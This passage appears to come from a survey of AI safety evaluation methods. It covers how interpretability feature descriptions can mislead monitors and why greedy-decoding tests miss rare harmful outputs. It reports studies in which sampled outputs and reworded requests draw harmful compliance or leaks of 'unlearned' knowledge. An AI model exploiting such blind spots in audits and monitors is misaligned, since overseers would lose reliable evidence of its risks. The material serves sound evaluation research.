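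A description can also score well on one test and badly on another. In a common test, a language model predicts a feature's activations from the description. Puri and colleagues found that many descriptions that scored well on this test had low purity, meaning that other concepts also activated the feature strongly. They measured purity using texts from both high and lower activation levels.

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much such scores depend on arbitrary choices. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description. For all four scores and both language models tested, these choices together caused more variation than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. In the smaller model, the random draw alone caused 59% of the variation in one score, while the design caused less than 7%.

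Average scores were fairly stable, but individual features' scores were not. For three of the four scores, the ten best features under one random draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance. An auditor who studied only the best-explained features might therefore be choosing them largely by luck, much as best-of-n favours outputs whose scores have lucky errors. Van der Ben and colleagues did not compare top examples with examples sampled across the range, so their results do not show which give better descriptions.

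### Whether the strongest activations are the clearest

Strong activations are often the easiest to understand, so it makes sense to start with them. Oikarinen and Weng cite a 2023 study in which people could often understand a neuron's very highest activations but quickly had difficulty as the range widened to include weaker ones.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They measured the clarity of each of 17,455 sparse autoencoder features, meaning how similar the feature's top 20 images looked to one another. Features with higher activations on these images tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.75.

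This correlation compares different features, so it does not show that a given feature is clearer at high activations than at low ones. Dreyer and colleagues also measured clarity only on each feature's top images. The snow neuron could score very well on that measure, because pictures of snow and skiing look alike and the dogs would not be included.

Even when the texts that activate a feature most strongly share a clear topic, they can give the wrong impression of the feature. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 texts. Its activation is 10 on the 100 texts about bribery and 1 on the other 9,900, which are about ordinary payments. The top 20 texts would all be about bribery, and "bribery" would be an accurate label for strong activations. But if a monitoring system raised an alarm whenever the feature was active, texts about ordinary payments would trigger 99% of the alarms.

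Sampling across the range of activations can mislead in the opposite direction. If an auditor divided these texts into four equal groups by activation and drew five at random from each, all the bribery texts would be in the top group but would make up only 4% of it. The chance of drawing even one would be about 18%. The auditor would probably conclude that the feature is about payments and miss its strongest and most specific response. Looking at both the top examples and the wider sample would avoid both mistakes.

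## Testing a model by one greedy output

Safety researchers often test a language model by giving it each prompt once and reading the greedy output. This output shows what the model usually does if most samples agree with it. It can't measure how often the model does something rare, because repeating the test gives much the same output. A harmful greedy output proves that the model can cause that harm, but a harmless one doesn't rule out worse outputs.

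### Whether samples agree with the greedy output

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they drew ten samples. At a temperature of 1, with the least probable tokens cut off, about 94% to 99% of the samples were also refusals, depending on the model and the set of prompts. A greedy refusal is therefore a good guide to how the model usually responds.

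A single greedy output is a worse guide to what happens over repeated attempts. For 3% to 17% of the refused prompts, at least one of the ten samples was not a refusal, and at a temperature of 2 the range was 15% to 38%. Some of these answers were harmless, because models also refuse some harmless prompts.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy output matched the majority label of five greedy runs 98.7% of the time, and a single sample at temperature 1 matched the majority label of five samples 90.3% of the time. The 98.7% shows that greedy tests are repeatable, but not that they predict sampled outputs, because all five runs were greedy. Both figures are slightly too high, since the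 single output was one of the five that determined the majority.

Greedy outputs are not perfectly repeatable either. The five greedy runs gave identical text for 73.4% of the prompts with Llama but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, which can change with the other requests a server is processing. In the paper's example, a recipe continues with "eggs" with probability 50.0% and "butter" with probability 49.9%. A tiny rounding difference can change which word greedy decoding picks, and the text that follows may change too. Even without rounding differences, an auditor who saw "eggs" every time would not know that samples are almost evenly split between the two words.

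### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). For each request, they generated one greedy output and 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1. They counted an output as harmful if a judge model scored it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

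| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. On a subset of 100 requests, 100 samples per request produced at least one harmful output for 17% of the requests with Qwen2.5-7B and 11% with Llama-3.1-8B. Llama became the worse of the two only after about 1,000 samples per request. The order of the five models was otherwise the same under greedy decoding as after 10,000 samples.

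The two columns of the table differ in both the decoding rule and the number of outputs, but most of the increase comes from sampling more outputs. On average, a single random sample produces harmful outputs for no more requests than 100 samples do, so its rate on the subset was at most 11% for Llama-3.1-8B, 17% for Qwen2.5-7B and 5% for Phi-4. With 10,000 samples, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 74.0%.

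The true single-sample rates are probably much lower than these limits, because a request counts if even one of its 100 outputs is harmful. In Larsen's experiment, which used different prompts and a different judge, only 3.0% of responses at a temperature of 1 were compliant, the lowest rate of the four temperatures, including greedy decoding. However, Larsen suspects that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to help.

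Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to each of 100 requests once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who drew one sample per request would have a 1% chance of seeing any harmful answer. With 10,000 samples per request, the auditor would expect to find harmful answers to about 63 of the requests.

### How judge errors add up

A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 10,000 harmless outputs. If false alarms were equally likely for every output, a false-alarm rate of one in 7,400 could account for all of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%, and one in 51,000 could account for all of Olmo-3-7B's 17.9%.

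Judge models can easily make errors more often than that. Larsen compared two judges and found that one labeled 940 responses compliant out of the 30,453 that the other labeled refusals. One judge also labeled identical responses differently in 0.44% of pairs from Llama and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5.

False alarms probably don't explain most of Angell and colleagues' result, though. Most outputs from a safety-trained model are standard refusals, which a judge should rarely mistake for help. For 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged none of the 10,000 outputs. But judge errors could explain much of the smaller increases. Since flagged outputs are rare, people could check them by hand.

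False alarms also distort the result less when the auditor reports the rate of harmful outputs instead of whether there was at least one. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the measured rate, however many samples the auditor draws.

### How many samples are enough

If a model fails with probability p on each attempt, n independent samples all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When an auditor sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%:

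p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

| Samples | 95% upper bound if none fail | Chance of seeing a failure with a rate of 1 in 100 | Chance of seeing a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% | 0.01% |
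| 10 | 26% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | over 99.9% | 95% |

If a model fails on average once in 10,000 outputs, a test of 10,000 samples will miss the failure more than a third of the time. Bounding the failure rate requires random samples drawn with the settings that users get, so 10,000 greedy runs don't bound the rate under sampling.

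Angell and colleagues report that many safety tests, especially tests of jailbreaks, draw only one output per prompt, while others draw hundreds. Three hundred samples without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. If users sent the same prompt a million times, a rate just below that bound would produce almost 10,000 failures.

Seeing a few failures still leaves considerable uncertainty. If 10 of 10,000 samples are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. (Angell and colleagues give this example but misprint the upper end as 0.018%.)

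The best way to divide a fixed number of samples among prompts depends on what the auditor wants to know. To estimate the average failure rate over all the prompts that users send, one sample for each of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts is better than ten samples for each of 300. If none of the 3,000 samples fails, the average rate is probably below 0.1%. But the auditor still knows very little about any single prompt, which could fail every time if it is rare enough.

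### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

Importance sampling can estimate a low rate without waiting for the tested model to fail. It draws outputs from a second model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of output x under the tested model and the second model, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The tested model's rate of harmful outputs is then

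Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) [p(x)/q(x)] h(x)

where the sums run over all outputs. The right side is an average over outputs from the second model, so k samples x₁, …, x_k from that model give the estimate

(1/k) [h(x₁) p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(x_k) p(x_k)/q(x_k)]

For example, suppose that the tested model gives harmful outputs once in 10,000 attempts, and the second model gives them half the time, with each harmful output 5,000 times as probable as under the tested model. About 250 of 500 samples from the second model will be harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful output. The total is 250/5,000, or 0.05, and dividing it by the 500 samples gives an estimate of one in 10,000. Drawing 500 samples from the tested model instead would produce no harmful outputs 95% of the time.

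Real savings are smaller because p(x)/q(x) varies between outputs, so a few large values can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the tested model's weights.

They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request and left out requests for which none of those samples was harmful. Estimates far below 1 in 10,000, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, were therefore not checked this way. An estimate can easily be too low if the second model rarely produces a kind of harm that the tested model sometimes does.

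Pernice and Aranguri report in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that a newer method needs up to 30 times fewer rollouts. Their figure is not directly comparable with Angell and colleagues' because they measured how well the method predicts which requests a small model will comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) offer a more general framework in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. According to Angell and colleagues, their experiments mainly tested the readability of a small model's stories, not safety.

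### The worst a model can do

The worst behaviour depends on the prompt as well as the sample. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings weren't meant to get around any safeguards, yet they could change the estimated rate of harmful outputs by several orders of magnitude.

For each of 100 requests, they then drew 100 ordinary samples for the original wording and 100 for the rewording with the highest estimated rate. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 11% to 61% with Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% with Phi-4. Because these samples were new, the increase can't be due merely to picking rewordings whose estimates were high by chance.

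An auditor can also search for prompts that cause a chosen behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in use, and can miss others by searching among the wrong prompts. The search can prove that a failure is possible, but not that the model is safe.

### Information that a model should have forgotten

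Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private data, from a model without damaging its other abilities. Even a rare leak can matter, since someone who wants a password may need to see it only once. Yet *Leak@k* (2025) reports that most tests of unlearning still use greedy decoding.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding produced no leaks, but some sampled answers were correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%.

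An upper bound above 10% does not show that the model leaks more than 10% of the time, because the bound also depends on the number of samples. At 95% confidence, 28 samples without a single leak would still give a bound above 10%. The correct answers among the samples are clearer evidence that the knowledge remained.

For a test with only two results, leak or no leak, Scholten and colleagues use a standard confidence bound for proportions. If there are no leaks, it becomes the 3/n rule. They also give a bound for leaks that vary in size. If X is the share of the information that an answer reveals, then with confidence 1 − α,

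Pr(X > x) ≤ (share of samples with X > x) + √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

This bound holds for every threshold x at once, but it is much looser. With 1,024 samples and 95% confidence, the last term is 3.8%, so the bound can't go below that even if nothing leaks. An auditor who chooses one threshold in advance and uses the two-result bound gets 0.3%. To reach 0.1%, the general bound needs about 1.5 million samples, and the two-result bound needs about 3,000.

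Scholten and colleagues also tested unlearning methods on a benchmark of facts about fictional authors, scoring how closely each answer matched the facts the model should have forgotten. For two of the methods, the greedy score matched the samples' average. But individual samples varied considerably around that average, so some revealed much more than the greedy output did.

*Leak@k* illustrates how a leak can depend on a single token. Once a model has produced the first sensitive token, the ones that follow can become much more probable. Suppose the first token of a secret has a probability of 2% and the rest are then certain. Greedy decoding would never reveal the secret, but 100 samples would have an 87% chance of revealing it at least once.

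Scholten and colleagues address this problem by training the model to be less random when it answers questions about the forgotten material. This also makes greedy tests more accurate on that material, because the samples become more like the greedy output. *Leak@k* objects that unlearning should keep outputs diverse while ensuring that sensitive tokens never appear. Scholten and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by training the model to stay varied on other questions.

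### Correct answers that greedy decoding misses

Joshi and colleagues argue more broadly that deterministic tests hide both a model's abilities and its failures, including rare unsafe outputs. To test this for reasoning, they gave eight open models school mathematics problems and yes-or-no questions, and compared one greedy solution to each with 8 to 32 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 with the least probable tokens excluded. They report that the greedy answer was often wrong when at least one sample was right, which they call a "collapsed failure".

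They conclude that the models were able to solve these problems. But their comparison, like Angell and colleagues' table, sets one output against the best or worst of many. A model that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get at least one right answer in 16 attempts at each one more than 99.99% of the time. The share of correct samples would be much better evidence of ability.

Joshi and colleagues also found that the greedy solution was often much less probable than the most probable sampled solution. This confirms that greedy decoding can fail to find the mode, but a low probability alone doesn't make the greedy solution unrepresentative.

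### Forecasting failures after release

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before releasing a model to users who will send billions. Jones and colleagues therefore tried to forecast the worst prompt in a large set from a small one. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled output shows the behaviour in question. Suppose that one prompt in n has an elicitation probability of at least Q(n). For large n, they assume that

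−log Q(n) = C n^(−c)

where C and c are positive constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the small set.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The logarithm has halved from −8 to −4. The formula predicts another halving with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, which gives 1% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 10% for the riskiest in 100,000. A greedy test of the first 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no failures and no sign of this trend.

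Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-case probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

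Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled 100 to 500 outputs per prompt, and in 75% of cases it correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the developer tested, which is false for attackers who adapt to the model.

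Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own estimates for the reworded requests. They used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst of the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but the researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Forecasting results for entirely new requests would be harder.

### When a greedy test is appropriate

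Greedy tests take very little compute. Angell and colleagues needed 313 greedy outputs per model, compared with 3.13 million samples. A greedy test can quickly reveal prompts on which a model usually fails, and these are often the most urgent to fix.

A greedy test is also right for a product that decodes greedily, since sampling would reveal failures that its users never see. For such products, Larsen recommends one output per prompt. Rare failures then come mainly from rare prompts, so the auditor should test more prompts instead of drawing more samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies this case for small models that always choose the most probable token.

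Howard and colleagues propose a system that combines greedy decoding and sampling. It begins a response greedily. If the response is a refusal, the system returns it; otherwise, the system discards it and samples a response instead. At a temperature of 2, this raised the average share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. A greedy test would predict this system's refusals much better than those of a system that only samples at the same temperature.

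Greedy tests can also exaggerate a fault. Suppose one early token decides whether a model complies with a harmful request, and the model complies 51% of the time. The greedy output always complies, so the test overstates the rate by 49 percentage points. If the model complied 49% of the time, the greedy output would always refuse. In such cases, a greedy test rounds each prompt's failure rate to 0% or 100%. Over many prompts, these errors can cancel out if some rates are above 50% and others below. But a safety-trained model usually has low failure rates on nearly every prompt, so a greedy test rounds almost all of them down to zero.
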